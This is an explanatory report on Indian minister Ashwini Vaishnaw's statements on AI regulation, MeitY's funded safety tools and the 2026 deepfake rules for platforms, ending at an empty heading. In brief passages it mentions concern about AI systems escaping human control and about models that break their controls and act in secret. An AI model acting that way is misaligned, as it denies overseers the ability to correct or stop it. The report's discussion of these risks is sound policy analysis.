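# Ashwini Vaishnaw's public statements on AI safety, regulation and innovation, 2024 to 2026

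## Does Vaishnaw want a law on AI, and how has his answer changed?

Ashwini Vaishnaw is India's Minister of Electronics and Information Technology and the government's main public voice on AI policy. His ministry (MeitY) writes most of India's rules for online services. In 2024 he said India could have an AI law once there was political consensus for one. In 2025 he said the government leaned towards innovation and that passing a law would not be enough. In October 2026 he said the risks had grown enough that India should have a law. By early December 2026 MeitY had not published the consultation paper that is supposed to come before a draft.

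MeitY also runs the IndiaAI Mission, which the cabinet approved on 7 March 2024 with 10,371.92 crore rupees (about 104 billion) for five years. The money goes to computing power, datasets, Indian-built models, training, start-ups and safety. The Safe and Trusted AI pillar, which pays for safety tools and research, gets 20.46 crore rupees, or about 0.2% of the total. Those figures are in *Impact of Emergence of Artificial Intelligence and Related Issues* (2026), a report by the Standing Committee on Communications and Information Technology, which is made up of MPs from both houses of Parliament.

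India already has law that applies to AI, though it was not written with AI in mind. The Information Technology Act, 2000 (the IT Act) is the basic law on digital services. MeitY told the committee that the Act is technology-neutral, meaning it does not distinguish between AI and other computer systems. MeitY's IT Rules of 2021, issued under the Act, set duties for "intermediaries", the platforms that host or pass on what their users post. The rules are enforced through safe harbour, the protection in Section 79 of the Act that shields a platform from liability for its users' posts. A platform that neglects its duties loses this protection and can face prosecution. This works reasonably well for a deepfake (a video, image or sound made or altered with AI that passes for real) on a social network. It seems a worse fit for a dangerous flaw in a model, where there may be no post to take down.

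His statements about a new law also differ in weight. A written reply to Parliament is the most formal, because officials prepare the text and it goes on record as the government's position. In the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY)'s *Laws for Regulation of Use of AI* (2024), for example, Vaishnaw answered five questions that a member had submitted in advance with a single prepared statement. An oral answer to a supplementary question (a follow-up from the floor) is also on the record, but the minister has to compose it on the spot. A speech or an interview commits him politically but does little else, and often only a sentence or two of it is printed. None of these statements changes the law, and neither do the advisories that MeitY sends to platforms, which are not binding rules under Indian law, according to IAPP's *India's foray into regulating AI*.

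### 2023 and 2024: consensus first

In April 2023 the government told Parliament in writing that it was "not considering bringing a law or regulating the growth of AI". But the Carnegie Endowment (2024), which quotes the reply, finds that the government had alternated since 2022 between leaving AI alone and intervening directly, causing some confusion. One intervention was MeitY's advisory of 1 March 2024, which reminded platforms of their duties under the IT Rules and addressed their use of untested or unreliable AI models.

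By the summer of 2024, Vaishnaw's opposition to an AI law had become conditional. On 3 July, reporters at the Global IndiaAI Summit in New Delhi asked him on the sidelines when India would have rules for AI. "Discussions are on. It requires political consensus," he replied, as quoted in Outlook Business' *Discussions Around AI Regulations Ongoing; Political Consensus Required*. He added that all sections of society had to understand both the threats and the potential of AI, and "only then should we approach legal action".

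Vaishnaw was concerned about AI's risks from the start, but he said agreement was missing. In his speech at the same summit, he spoke of "a huge realisation" over the previous year about the dangers AI can pose to social institutions. According to India TV (2024), he pointed to misinformation in that year's general election and said AI multiplied the problem many times over.

Vaishnaw gave a formal reply on 6 December 2024 to Rajeev Shukla, a member of the Rajya Sabha (the upper house), who had asked whether the government was planning a law to regulate AI and, if not, why not. Vaishnaw answered neither question directly. He named hallucination, bias, misinformation and deepfakes as challenges, then listed existing measures: the IT Rules, the Digital Personal Data Protection Act of 2023, a committee on deepfakes, and an advisory group under the government's Principal Scientific Adviser that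 was working on a regulatory framework for AI specific to India. The reply presents the IT Rules as a response to the risks of AI, which is a little odd because MeitY issued them in February 2021, 21 months before ChatGPT came out.

Five days later, on 11 December, he was more forthcoming when a member of the Lok Sabha (the elected lower house) asked in a supplementary question whether the government planned an AI law. "We are open to the idea," Vaishnaw said, provided that the House agreed and there was consensus in society. Business Standard's *Modi govt believes in democratising technology* (2024) also reports why he thought consensus would be hard to reach: somebody has to be accountable for fake narratives, and the legal framework has to change for that, but such a change is in tension with freedom of speech.

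Vaishnaw's reply was a yes in principle, but it is easy to read too much into it. He was speaking unscripted, and nobody can measure the condition he attached, so he could have kept to that answer for a decade without contradicting himself.

### 2025: the tilt towards innovation

MeitY meanwhile went ahead with guidelines. On 6 January 2025 it published a draft report on AI governance, by a subcommittee of the advisory group, for public comment. It had received more than 100 suggestions by 19 March, according to Storyboard18's *Public consultation on AI Governance Guidelines Development completed* (2025). The Internet Freedom Foundation (2025), an Indian digital-rights group, objected that the 20 days MeitY had at first allowed for comments were far too short for meaningful participation.

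Vaishnaw gave his clearest statement of priorities on 15 September 2025, at the launch of a report on AI and economic growth. He said India balances regulation and innovation, but "whenever there is a trade-off, we consciously tilt ...". He contrasted this with Europe, which he said tilts towards regulation, laws and regulatory bodies. Outlook Business' *India Bets on Innovation Over Regulation in AI* also reports that he described AI safety as a technical problem more than a legal one. He gave the example of the IndiaAI Safety Institute, a network of institutions that each work on a specific problem.

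A month later, at the NDTV World Summit in October 2025, he put the point more strongly. NDTV's *'India Will Have Deepfake Regulations Very Soon'* (2025) quotes him as saying that "the world of AI cannot be regulated simply by passing a law" and that there has to be a technical solution. But he also promised regulations on deepfakes in the same appearance, because he was arguing for what he calls a techno-legal approach, which combines technical tools with legal rules.

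MeitY released the final AI Governance Guidelines, which are not binding, on 5 November 2025. They consist of seven principles, recommendations under six headings, an action plan with short-, medium- and long-term steps, and practical advice for companies and regulators. The principles are trust; people first; innovation over restraint; fairness and equity; accountability; understandable by design; and safety, resilience and sustainability. The third more or less restates Vaishnaw's September remark as official policy.

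The most formal statement of the period came from Vaishnaw's junior minister, Jitin Prasada, who told the Rajya Sabha on 19 December 2025 that under the Guidelines "a new horizontal AI law is not required at this stage". A horizontal law covers every sector at once. The Press Information Bureau's *India AI Governance Guidelines do not allow unrestricted deployment of high-risk AI* (2025) records the statement, which is also the best official version of the case for waiting. The argument is that bodies such as the financial regulators already have legal powers over the companies in their fields and remain responsible for enforcement there, while the IT Act and the data-protection law cover much of the rest. On this view, principles are also easier to revise than a statute when the technology changes quickly, and they don't stifle innovation.

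The same statement contains much of the case against this approach. Prasada told the house that the Guidelines create no independent audits, no appeals and no new oversight bodies. He also said that they "do not allow" unrestricted deployment of high-risk AI, but the Guidelines are non-binding, so this prohibition holds only where an existing law or regulator backs it. Existing laws may also have gaps. According to IANS's *Govt coming out with paper on AI regulations next month* (2026), the Guidelines recommend a review to find them in areas including liability, data protection, copyright, content authentication and the misuse of generative AI.

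Outside critics had raised concerns months before the final text, so their comments don't assess it. Down To Earth's magazine article *Update Required* (April 2025) argued that India needs to upgrade its legislation to deal with the effects of AI. The Internet Freedom Foundation's comments on the draft asked for an inclusive, transparent approach anchored in the constitution. The audits, appeals and overseer that Prasada described as missing in December are safeguards that a voluntary framework leaves out almost by definition. They matter most to people harmed by AI systems in fields without a strong regulator. The case for waiting is strongest in banking and insurance, which have regulators with legal powers, and weakest in fields that have none.

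### 2026: from "may be required" to a threshold

At the India AI Impact Summit in February 2026, Vaishnaw still described a techno-legal approach to containing harms, according to the edited remarks in *Ashwini Vaishnaw, Union Minister of Electronics and Information Technology* (2026). Parliament made the first official push for a law that year.

On 30 March 2026 the Standing Committee on Communications and Information Technology, chaired by Nishikant Dubey, presented its 27th report. The committee noted that several countries already had binding laws against the misuse of AI, and urged the government to "explore the possibility" of a single broad law of that kind for India. It also asked the government to consider age restrictions on certain platforms. It named financial fraud, intimidation and deepfakes as harms, and said women and children most needed protection. Such recommendations don't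 bind the government.

Another passage in the report seems to conflict with the December statement. The Ministry of Home Affairs told the committee that a Digital India Act was "currently under formulation", to replace the IT Act and create a central legal framework for emerging AI issues. The committee hoped Parliament would pass it soon. MeitY's position, however, was that India didn't need a cross-sector AI law yet. The two positions are compatible, since a new IT Act with some AI provisions isn't a dedicated AI law, but an MP could reasonably have found them confusing.

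Vaishnaw's own shift became public on 9 June 2026, in an interview with the news agency PTI. He said that the current IT law long predated the rapid emergence of AI and that a new legal framework may be required (The Pioneer, *Time has come for separate AI law, says IT Secretary*, 2026). He added that the government was talking to industry and would try to balance innovation and regulation.

On 3 July S. Krishnan, the ministry's top civil servant, went a little further. He said MeitY had so far used the IT Rules and other existing law, but "probably the time has come to look at a separate legislation". He gave no timetable, and said only that officials could prepare a draft. Krishnan presented this as consistent with earlier statements by him and the minister that they would look at AI regulation when the time was right, and said that time was now approaching.

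Vaishnaw never ruled out a law in 2024 or 2025, and the phrase "at this stage" allowed for one later. But his test for a law had changed by 2026. In 2024 he was waiting for agreement in the House and in society, while in 2026 he and Krishnan were talking about whether the law had kept up with the technology.

On 8 October 2026 Vaishnaw said he would ask his department for a "regulation-focused consultation paper", with safety as its most important point, and that it would come out within a month. Hindustan Times' *India to release AI regulation consultation paper within a month* (2026) described the paper as the foundation of a techno-legal framework. Aryan (2026), in *India to release AI regulation consultation paper within 30 days, says Vaishnaw*, listed its announced scope as safety, a human-first approach, skilling, inclusivity and limits on harm, and Free Press Journal's *Govt Plans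 To Release Consultation Paper On AI Regulation Within A Month* added psychological risks. Vaishnaw repeated that legislation alone could not govern AI, and he said that industry would have to take primary responsibility for tackling its risks.

Fifteen days later, at the NDTV World Summit on 23 October, he said explicitly that the risks of AI had crossed a "threshold" that called for legislation. The word "threshold" comes from Hindustan Times' *Govt to issue consultation paper on a new AI law* (2026). A year earlier, he had told the same event that a law would not be enough by itself. His timetable had become less definite. EconoTimes' *India Plans Public Consultation on AI Law in Coming Weeks* (2026) reported that he spoke of "coming weeks" and gave no date. He named banking, manufacturing, services, finance and insurance as sectors that were adopting AI quickly, but set out no obligations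 for them. He also called for leading AI countries to share principles for evaluating the technology.

These 2026 statements are clearer than anything he said before, but he made them in an interview and at two public events, whereas the refusals of April 2023 and December 2025 were formal statements to Parliament. The October remarks settle whether he personally favours a law, but they are much weaker evidence of what the government will introduce, or when.

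### What changed his mind?

EconoTimes noted that Vaishnaw did not say on 23 October what had prompted the change, so any explanation involves some inference.

Deepfakes are the harm he talks about most readily. On 8 October he called them a nuisance that can cause huge problems in society, because people believe them and get lured into doing wrong things. There is good evidence that deepfakes are a motive for a law, but they explain its timing less well, because he had been warning about AI-driven misinformation since July 2024 without concluding that India needed a new law. MeitY had also tightened the IT Rules on deepfakes in February 2026, and Krishnan said in July that existing provisions had so far been adequate for initial concerns of that kind. If deepfakes were the only reason, the push for a law would probably have come before the new rules.

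Advice from Parliament fits the timing better. The committee reported about ten weeks before the PTI interview, and it asked for roughly what Vaishnaw then began to discuss. But the main evidence for its influence is the order of events, and the recommendation was soft enough that a reluctant minister could have acknowledged it without acting on it. My guess is that it did more to make a change of position easier to defend than to cause one.

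The remaining possible explanation is the growing capability of the most advanced models, above all in cyberattacks. Much of the support for it comes from reporters' framing. *Govt weighs new AI law as evolving technology raises fresh concerns* (Kumar, 2026) set Krishnan's July remarks against worries about cyber threats as well as deepfakes. IANS wrote of a "mounting menace of cyber attacks" in its account of the 8 October speech, but the phrase is the agency's, not the minister's. Andhrajyothy's *ఏఐ నియంత్రణకు చట్టం?* ("A law to control AI?", 2026) also added its own context, opening with worldwide concern about models that break their controls and act in secret.

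Officials were also worried about losing access to advanced AI systems. In June 2026, TelecomLive's *Govt set to revamp IndiaAI Mission, higher outlay under discussion* reported plans to rebuild the IndiaAI Mission around sovereignty, safety, talent and research. Recent restrictions on access to these systems had reinforced the concern about sovereignty, so the government was thinking about frontier models in the month of the PTI interview. But the fear of losing access to powerful models is an argument for building Indian ones, and only indirectly for regulating them.

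The closest thing to official support for the frontier-model explanation came when the consultation paper was delayed. On 6 December 2026, about four weeks after Vaishnaw's deadline had passed, Hindustan Times' *MeitY cites developments in advanced AI models as consultation paper delayed* (2026) reported that the ministry had given advanced models as the reason. The newspaper placed the delay amid global concerns over AI and encryption. MeitY was explaining why the paper was late, not why Vaishnaw wants a law. Still, its reason makes the frontier-model explanation more plausible than it was in October, since the ministry evidently thinks these developments bear on what the paper should contain. Advanced models are likely to keep developing while officials finish the text, so MeitY may face the same problem again.

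## What does he mean by a "techno-legal" approach, and which Indian tools does it rest on?

Vaishnaw uses "techno-legal" to mean that a law can't make AI safe by itself, so the state must also fund tools that detect or prevent harm. He has held this view even as he changed his mind about whether India needs an AI law. The main Indian tools are 13 research projects that MeitY funds through the Safe and Trusted AI pillar. MeitY has named the projects and their builders, but its announcements contain very little about whether the tools work.

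### The argument

Vaishnaw gave one of his fullest accounts of the techno-legal approach on 15 September 2025, at an event of NITI Aayog, the government's policy think tank. Daily Excelsior's *India adopts techno legal approach for AI safety* reports that he complained that many parts of the world treat AI safety as a legal challenge, passing a law and then "believ[ing] that AI safety will come". He said India would let people use the technology and "evolve into getting the right regulatory structure", without prescribing it through a law.

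Vaishnaw makes two claims here. The first, that a law is not enough, is hard to dispute, because a rule against deepfakes does little good if police, platforms and judges can't tell which clips are fake. The second, that the law should wait until people have used the technology for a while, is much easier to dispute. A country can fund detectors and pass a law requiring companies to use them in the same year. By October 2026 Vaishnaw no longer wanted to wait but still held that a law was not enough, so the label "techno-legal" still applied to his position.

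He had made the same case in a signed article for the Press Information Bureau, apparently from early 2025. In it, he placed India between "heavy-handed" regulation, which he said risks stifling innovation, and "market-driven governance", which he said often concentrates power in a few hands. He wrote that the government was funding projects at top universities and the Indian Institutes of Technology (IITs, the leading public engineering schools) to build tools against deepfakes, privacy problems and cyber threats. He gave the Lok Sabha much the same account on 30 July 2025, according to ANI's *India to host AI Impact Summit in February 2026*.

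In October 2025 he said that combining a technical solution with regulation would work better than the approach of the European Union, where "they simply focus on regulating things", according to The Pioneer's *Regulation on deepfakes soon, two semiconductor units operational now*. He offered no evidence for this in the reported remarks, and India had few finished tools at that point on which to base a comparison.

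He was most specific about the tools on 20 January 2026, on a World Economic Forum panel in Davos titled "AI Power Play, No Referees" (Digital India, *India in first bouquet of AI Nations, focused on diffusion and ROI*, 2026). According to News On AIR's *Union Minister Vaishnaw says AI regulation must follow techno-legal approach* (2026), he said India was developing technology to reduce bias, detect deepfakes reliably and ensure "proper unlearning" before anyone deploys a model. He said deepfake detectors had to be accurate enough to withstand judicial scrutiny. Patel (2026), in *India adopts 'techno-legal' approach to regulate AI, minister says*, described the aim as "court-admissible safeguards" that pair legislation with homegrown tools.

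### A safety institute without a building

The IndiaAI Safety Institute is supposed to organise this work. Vaishnaw calls it a virtual institute and its members nodes.

The government had consulted industry, academics, civil society and international bodies on how to set up the institute, according to a reply in the Rajya Sabha (2024). An MP also asked whether the institute would be an advisory body and not a regulator, and MeitY answered by describing the consultation, according to *Indian MPs are also curious about AI*, a review by CeRAI, a research centre at IIT Madras. IndiaAI, the MeitY division that runs the IndiaAI Mission and incubates the institute, then set out a hub-and-spoke model in *India Takes the Lead* (2025). Universities, research bodies and companies join the hub and take up projects under the Safe and Trusted AI pillar.

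IndiaAI publishes a list of themes and invites proposals, a committee with outside experts picks the winners, and each winning team works on its own problem, such as machine unlearning at IIT Jodhpur. MeitY told the Standing Committee on Communications and Information Technology that the AI Safety Institute is also supposed to work with its foreign counterparts on shared safety standards.

This is a cheap way to start because the laboratories and researchers already exist, but a problem gets a node only if somebody submits a good enough proposal. The second call for proposals included themes on watermarking and on AI risk assessment and management, but none of the five projects IndiaAI chose falls under either theme. Because the projects are separate, it is also unclear who would examine a complete AI system, in which several of these problems can occur together.

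### The 13 projects

The first round drew more than 2,000 proposals. In December 2024, MeitY listed the eight winners in two replies to Parliament, one of which was *AI Governance and Development* (2024). The second round opened on 10 December 2024 and drew more than 400 proposals. MeitY's *IndiaAI Scales Up Safe AI Efforts with Cutting-Edge Solutions for Deepfake Detection* (2025) announced the five winners on 7 October 2025.

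| Project | Builders | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| **First round (2024)** | | |
| Machine unlearning | IIT Jodhpur | Remove the influence of chosen data from generative models |
| Synthetic data | IIT Roorkee | Generate artificial data to reduce bias in datasets, and reduce bias in the training process |
| Bias in health care | National Institute of Technology Raipur | Reduce bias in health-care AI |
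| Explainable AI for security | DIAT Pune, Mindgraph Technology | Make security AI explainable while preserving privacy |
| Robust privacy-preserving models | IIT Delhi, IIIT Delhi, IIT Dharwad, Telecommunication Engineering Centre (TEC) | Develop learning algorithms that protect privacy and still work under attack |
| Nishpaksh | IIIT Delhi, TEC | Assess the fairness of models |
| ParakhAI | Civic Data Labs | Open-source toolkit for auditing algorithms with public participation |
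| Track-LLM | Amrita Vishwa Vidyapeetham, TEC | Test the transparency and risks of large language models |
| **Second round (2025)** | | |
| Saakshya | IIT Jodhpur, IIT Madras | Detect deepfakes with several AI agents that can look up reference material |
| AI Vishleshak | IIT Mandi, Himachal Pradesh's Directorate of Forensic Services | Detect audio-visual deepfakes and forged handwritten signatures |
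| Voice deepfake detection | IIT Kharagpur | Detect fake voices in real time |
| Gender bias in agricultural AI | Digital Futures Lab, Karya | Build public benchmarks for language models used in farming |
| Anvil | Globals ITES, IIIT Dharwad | Attack generative AI systems on purpose to find their weaknesses |

These announcements give no budget, test result or deployment for any of the 13 projects. Even if the pillar's entire five-year budget went to them, each would get at most about 1.6 crore (16 million) rupees on average. IndiaAI's separate innovation challenge offers winners up to 1 crore rupees each.

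Two MPs asked whether two of the first-round projects had measurable objectives and timelines. Vaishnaw's written reply of 11 December 2024 gave each project an objective and a duration of two years, but no measurable target. If the two years began around the date of the reply, both projects are due to finish around December 2026.

One of the two is Nishpaksh, which is meant to check models against a fairness standard from TEC, the telecom department's technical body. An assessor first rates a system's risk of bias, then sets thresholds for the fairness measures and tests the system against them. The procedure is sensible and more concrete than most of what MeitY has published about these projects. But the standard is voluntary, so a company with a biased model can decline the assessment.

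Machine unlearning probably best illustrates what Vaishnaw means by a "techno-legal" approach. Deleting someone's file from a database does not remove its influence on a model already trained on it, because the model does not store its training data as a list of records. The safest remedy is to retrain the model without the file, which is very expensive for a large model. Unlearning methods try to approximate that result by adjusting the existing model. India's data-protection law gives people a right to request erasure of their personal data, and if a court applied that right to a trained model, the company would need a method like this to comply. Someone would also have to check that the model had lost the information and had not just stopped repeating it. Vaishnaw's phrase "proper unlearning" does not specify what that check would be.

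### How accurate is accurate enough for a court?

In the reported Davos remarks, Vaishnaw did not specify how accurate a detector must be to withstand judicial scrutiny. No single figure would be enough, because a judge's ability to rely on a positive result depends on the detector's false positive rate (the share of genuine clips it wrongly flags) and on the share of tested clips that are fake.

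In an invented example, a detector catches 95% of fakes and wrongly flags 5% of genuine clips. A forensic laboratory runs it on 1,000 disputed clips, half of them fake. It flags 475 fakes and 25 genuine clips, so a flagged clip is fake 95% of the time. That seems accurate enough for at least some purposes.

Suppose the police run the same detector on 10,000 clips from seized phones, and only 1% of those are fake. It catches 95 of the 100 fakes, but it also flags 495 of the 9,900 genuine clips, so only about 16% of the 590 flagged clips are fake. The detector is as accurate as before, but a positive result, which was strong evidence then, is now only a reason to look more closely. To bring the share of fakes among flagged clips back above 90%, the detector would have to wrongly flag only about 0.1% of genuine clips.

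An expert witness could avoid part of this problem by reporting only that the detector is 19 times as likely to flag a fake as a genuine clip (95% divided by 5%), and leaving the judge to combine that with the other evidence. But the 5% has to be right for clips like the one in the case. A rate measured on clean laboratory recordings may not hold for a video that people have compressed and forwarded many times, or for a fake from a generator released after the test. A false positive can also help the guilty by discrediting a genuine recording of a crime.

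AI Vishleshak looks closest to what a court would need. A state forensic directorate is helping to build it, and the project's stated aims include explaining its results, resisting deliberate attempts to fool it and coping with unfamiliar kinds of material. Without published error rates, it is impossible to judge whether it meets those aims.

### What he counts as AI safety

Vaishnaw's lists of risks vary with the occasion but overlap heavily. His 2025 article named deepfakes, privacy and cybersecurity. At Davos he talked about bias and deepfakes. On 8 October 2026 he listed cybersecurity, safety, user harm, psychological disorders and deepfakes, according to The New Indian Express' *AI regulation framework in a month, safety and deepfakes key focus* (2026). MeitY told the parliamentary committee that it views AI governance in terms of "user harm or derived user harm", which covers most of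 these items fairly well because they involve harm to people who use an AI system or are targeted by someone who does.

Researchers who work on the most advanced models often use "AI safety" differently. They worry about loss of control, where an AI system pursues its own course and people can't correct or stop it, and about dangerous capabilities, such as helping someone build a weapon or break into critical systems. Vaishnaw's reported remarks in September 2025, at Davos and on 8 October 2026 don't specifically address either risk in frontier models. The closest topic is cybersecurity, which he named as a general concern without discussing what a particular class of model can do. Hindustan Times reported that MeitY mentioned advanced models when explaining the late consultation paper, but that explanation came from the ministry, not from him.

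The funded projects follow the same pattern. Anvil involves attacking AI systems, but penetration testing normally checks whether an outsider can break into or misuse a system, not whether the system could help its user break into a power grid. Track-LLM includes risk assessment, which its builders could in principle extend to dangerous capabilities, but MeitY's one-line description doesn't mention those capabilities.

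These priorities are defensible, because deepfakes and biased systems already harm people in India and so small a pillar can't do everything. But Indians also use frontier models from abroad, and a safety programme that concentrates on today's harms to users will be of little help if those models turn out to be dangerous in other ways. CeRAI pointed out after the winter session of 2024 that MPs were already worried about more than deepfakes and privacy, though the other harms they raised were to jobs and education, not loss of control.

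### Why build the tools in India?

Vaishnaw's own reasons are mostly about capability. In September 2025 he said it was very important for India to be a front-runner in developing and using AI, with research and talent at the core. In his signed article he argued that large Indian datasets would reduce bias and make AI systems more accurate.

MeitY has argued more directly for Indian safety tools. It told the parliamentary committee that the pillar would produce 25 tools and frameworks, trained on Indian datasets and adapted to Indian needs. Its October 2025 release referred to the country's "unique socio-technical context". IndiaAI says the safety institute should find approaches to AI safety that are relevant to the developing world.

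This argument is persuasive for some of the projects. A voice detector trained mainly on English may do badly on Tamil or Bhojpuri, and a fairness test designed around American racial categories could miss caste. The argument is less persuasive for machine unlearning, where the basic method should work much the same in any country. A better argument for that project is that India needs people who understand the technique well enough to check a foreign company's claim to have used it.

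### Tools without duties

The most obvious objection is that a tool doesn't oblige anyone to act. A detector can show that a video is fake, but it can't make a platform remove it or compensate the person in it. The parliamentary committee made a related point in March 2026, when it asked MeitY to ensure that AI governance was "not limited to technology development and consensus-building" but also included standards, stringent monitoring, transparency and accountability.

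MeitY says the duties come from existing law. In *Leveraging AI to Improve Governance and Public Services*, a written reply to the Rajya Sabha on 20 December 2024, Vaishnaw cited the IT Rules and safe harbour for platforms, and the data-protection law for organisations that process personal data.

That is a good answer for deepfakes on a social network and for misuse of personal data, where the tools would help enforce existing duties. It works less well for bias, because neither of the laws in the reply requires a hospital to test its diagnostic software for bias before using it on patients. The Raipur project could succeed completely and still change nothing at a hospital that chooses not to use its results. Unlearning before deployment has the same weakness as long as the minister only recommends it.

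The other objection is the shortage of results. In March 2026 the government magazine New India Samachar (2026) still described the tools as under development. On 30 July 2026 Jitin Prasada, Vaishnaw's junior minister, told the Lok Sabha that the government had approved 13 responsible AI projects. IANS's *Govt strengthens rules to curb AI deepfakes* (2026) says all 13 are for deepfake detection, but only three are. It reports what those three are meant to do but gives no figures on how well they do it. The second-round teams had been at work for less than ten months by then, so it would be unfair to call them failures. The first-round teams have had about two years, and an error rate or a list of users from any of them would be the first real evidence for Vaishnaw's side.

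## What has he said about deepfakes, and what did his ministry require of platforms?

Vaishnaw says that deepfakes damage the trust a society depends on, and that platforms, AI developers and creators must all take responsibility for them. In February 2026 his ministry, MeitY, amended the IT Rules to make platforms block some AI-made content, label the rest, and obey takedown orders within three hours. The three-hour deadline and a duty to block copies automatically both apply to all unlawful posts, including those with no AI-made content. Two petitioners had challenged the duty to block copies in the Delhi High Court by the end of November.

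### His case against deepfakes

In December 2024, Vaishnaw told the Lok Sabha that somebody had to be accountable for fake narratives, referring to misinformation in general. At the NDTV World Summit in October 2025, he began with the people whom deepfakes depict. He said a deepfake can attach someone's face and voice to a message that has nothing to do with them, and that people have a right to prevent harmful uses of both. The Pioneer quotes him as speaking of uses harmful "for society", so his concern went beyond the victim's reputation. In December 2025, he described the problem to the Lok Sabha as a threat to democracy.

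Vaishnaw gave his broadest warning about deepfakes on 16 February 2026, at a side event of the AI Impact Summit. "Misinformation, disinformation and deepfakes are attacking the foundation of our society," he told Charles Rivkin, head of the Motion Picture Association, which represents the big American film studios, according to BestMediaInfo. He meant trust between institutions, including the family, social identities and structures of government. He offered no evidence in the reported remarks, but the claim is plausible because people who learn that any video may be fake can also stop believing genuine ones.

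He told Rivkin that free speech "has to be with responsibility on the person who's speaking", but also that platforms, AI models and creators all had to make sure technology strengthened trust. He called protecting children non-negotiable and asked for "very strict legal as well as technical measures" against the misuse of AI content involving minors.

NDTV reports that at the NDTV summit Vaishnaw agreed that people use AI for fun and humour, for example to make a young person look old, and said such uses should be encouraged. With Rivkin, he defended creators' intellectual property and said AI should complement human creativity without diluting it.

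### From the draft to the final rules

MeitY published draft rules on 22 October 2025, four days after the NDTV appearance, and took comments until 6 November. The law firm Nishith Desai Associates says in *Proposed rules for AI-generated content amid deepfake concerns* that MeitY was responding to the growing misuse of deepfakes and other synthetic media.

MeitY's draft *Information Technology (Intermediary Guidelines and Digital Media Ethics Code) Amendment Rules, 2025* (2025) defined synthetically generated information as any information created or altered with a computer so that it "reasonably appears to be authentic or true", which was broad enough to include text. The draft required a label covering at least 10% of the picture. For audio, the disclosure had to come in the first 10% of the running time, so a ten-minute recording in a cloned voice would have needed one during, or perhaps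 throughout, the first minute.

MeitY dropped both provisions from the final *Information Technology (Intermediary Guidelines and Digital Media Ethics Code) Amendment Rules, 2026* (2026), which it notified on 10 February and brought into force on 20 February. The definition now covers only sound, images and video that appear real and show a person or event in a way that people are likely to find "indistinguishable from a natural person or real-world event". It excludes AI-written essays and obvious cartoons.

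There are three exemptions:

- routine or good-faith editing, such as colour correction, noise reduction or compression, that does not materially change the meaning
- good-faith preparation of documents, presentations, teaching material and research, including hypothetical illustrations, unless the result is a false document or record
- use of a computer only to improve things like accessibility, translation or searchability, without changing any material part of the original

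The day after the notification, MeitY issued an FAQ confirming the exemption for educational uses, according to India TV's *Good faith AI use exempt as India tightens synthetic content rules* (2026). None of the exemptions mentions satire or parody, so a comedian's convincing imitation of a minister's voice needs at least a label. This is surprising given what Vaishnaw had said about humour.

The rules require services that let people make or share synthetic content to use reasonable technical measures to keep out unlawful material. This includes sexual abuse material, intimate images shared without consent, false documents, content about obtaining explosives or arms, and false depictions of a real person or event that are likely to deceive. All other synthetic content must carry a prominent label and, as far as technically feasible, permanent metadata that identifies the service used to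 make it. Services must not help users remove the label or metadata.

At the summit's closing briefing on 20 February, the day the rules took effect, Vaishnaw said watermarking was essential so that people know what they are looking at. His remarks can give the impression that a label is enough, but MeitY requires platforms to block deceptive fakes of real people. The labelling and blocking duties overlap awkwardly, because a clear label may be what stops a clip from being likely to deceive.

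Before a post goes online, the largest platforms, which the rules call significant social media intermediaries, must also ask the user whether it is synthetic and check the answer by technical means. They must label the post if either the user or the check confirms that it is synthetic.

MeitY also shortened four deadlines, listed in MeitY's *IT Act & Rules*, its answers to common questions:

| What the platform receives | Old deadline | New deadline |
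|---|---|---|
| Order from a court or authorised official | 36 hours | 3 hours |
| Complaint about nudity, intimate images, morphed images or impersonation | 24 hours | 2 hours |
| Other complaint asking for removal of prohibited content | 72 hours | 36 hours |
| General complaint | 15 days | 7 days |

The October draft included none of these cuts, so the public had no chance to comment on the three-hour limit in that consultation. The draft also did not include the list of synthetic content that services must block.

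On 21 April 2026 MeitY proposed tightening its labelling rule, as ThePrint's *Govt pitches continuous on-screen label for AI-generated content, extends public feedback deadline* (2026) reports. The proposal would replace "prominent visibility" with a "continuous and clearly visible" label for the whole length of the content, so a notice in the opening seconds would no longer be enough. This would help viewers who join halfway through or receive a short extract, but it would do nothing about fakes that nobody labelled. In June exchange4media's *AI era may need a new rulebook* (2026) still described the change as a proposal.

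### A fake video of a candidate

Suppose that two days before an election, someone uses an online AI service to make a realistic video of a candidate announcing her withdrawal, then uploads it to a large platform at 8 a.m.

The AI service should have refused to make the video, because it falsely shows a real person saying something in a way likely to deceive voters. If its maker used a program on his own laptop, there may have been no service that could refuse. When he uploads the video, the platform must ask him whether it is synthetic. He answers no, so detection depends on the platform's own check. If the check identifies the fake, the platform must at least label it, and should keep it off the site because it is deceptive. If the check misses it, the platform has not necessarily broken the rules, which require "reasonable and proportionate" measures and penalise a platform that knowingly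 allows such content.

To get a takedown order, the candidate must ask a court or an official whom the government has authorised in writing. A police officer who issues the notice must be a Deputy Inspector General or above. The three hours start when the platform receives the order, however long the video has been online. If the order arrives at 11:00, the platform has until 14:00, and by then voters may have been watching the video for six hours.

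She can also complain directly to the platform that the video impersonates her, which is quicker because the platform must then act within two hours. If she complained at 8:30, it would have to act by 10:30, before the order in this example arrived. As a victim, she may also be able to learn who uploaded the video, because the rules allow platforms to disclose a violator's identity where other law permits.

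If the platform misses the deadline, it risks losing its safe harbour for that video, though anyone who sued or prosecuted it would still have to show that the video broke some law. Removing too much carries less legal risk, since a platform does not lose safe harbour by taking content down in compliance with the rules.

### Is three hours too short?

Policy Circle's *IT Rules Amendment* gives the best argument for the deadline, which is that most of the harm comes early. After 36 hours people have already copied and re-uploaded a clip, so removing the original achieves little. In the candidate's case, the old limit could have left the video up until the evening before the vote.

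The main objection is that platforms will remove lawful posts to be safe. Newsreel Asia notes that whether a post is illegal in India often depends on context, such as whether it is satire, journalism or political speech. The platform bears the legal risk if it leaves a doubtful post up, while the user has little time to contest a removal. Singh (2026), in *MeitY unveils tougher rules for AI content*, adds that smaller platforms will struggle most with the costs. The rules also affect other companies, because Indian law defines "intermediary" very broadly. The law firm Freshfields explains in *India targets deepfakes and AI-generated content* that the term includes search engines, web hosts, telecom operators and online marketplaces.

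The government has answered doubts about whether platforms can comply by saying the duties are "not something beyond their capability", as quoted by ThePrint. That is probably true of deleting a post, which takes seconds. Deciding whether the order is justified takes longer, and a company could meet every deadline by deleting posts without checking the orders.

Newsreel Asia also doubts that automated tools can reliably recognise AI-made content across India's many languages and social contexts. The detectors that MeitY is funding might eventually help, but the labelling duties took effect before MeitY had published any results for those detectors. Unreliable labels may also do harm, since viewers used to seeing labels could take an unlabelled fake as genuine.

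### Who decides what is unlawful?

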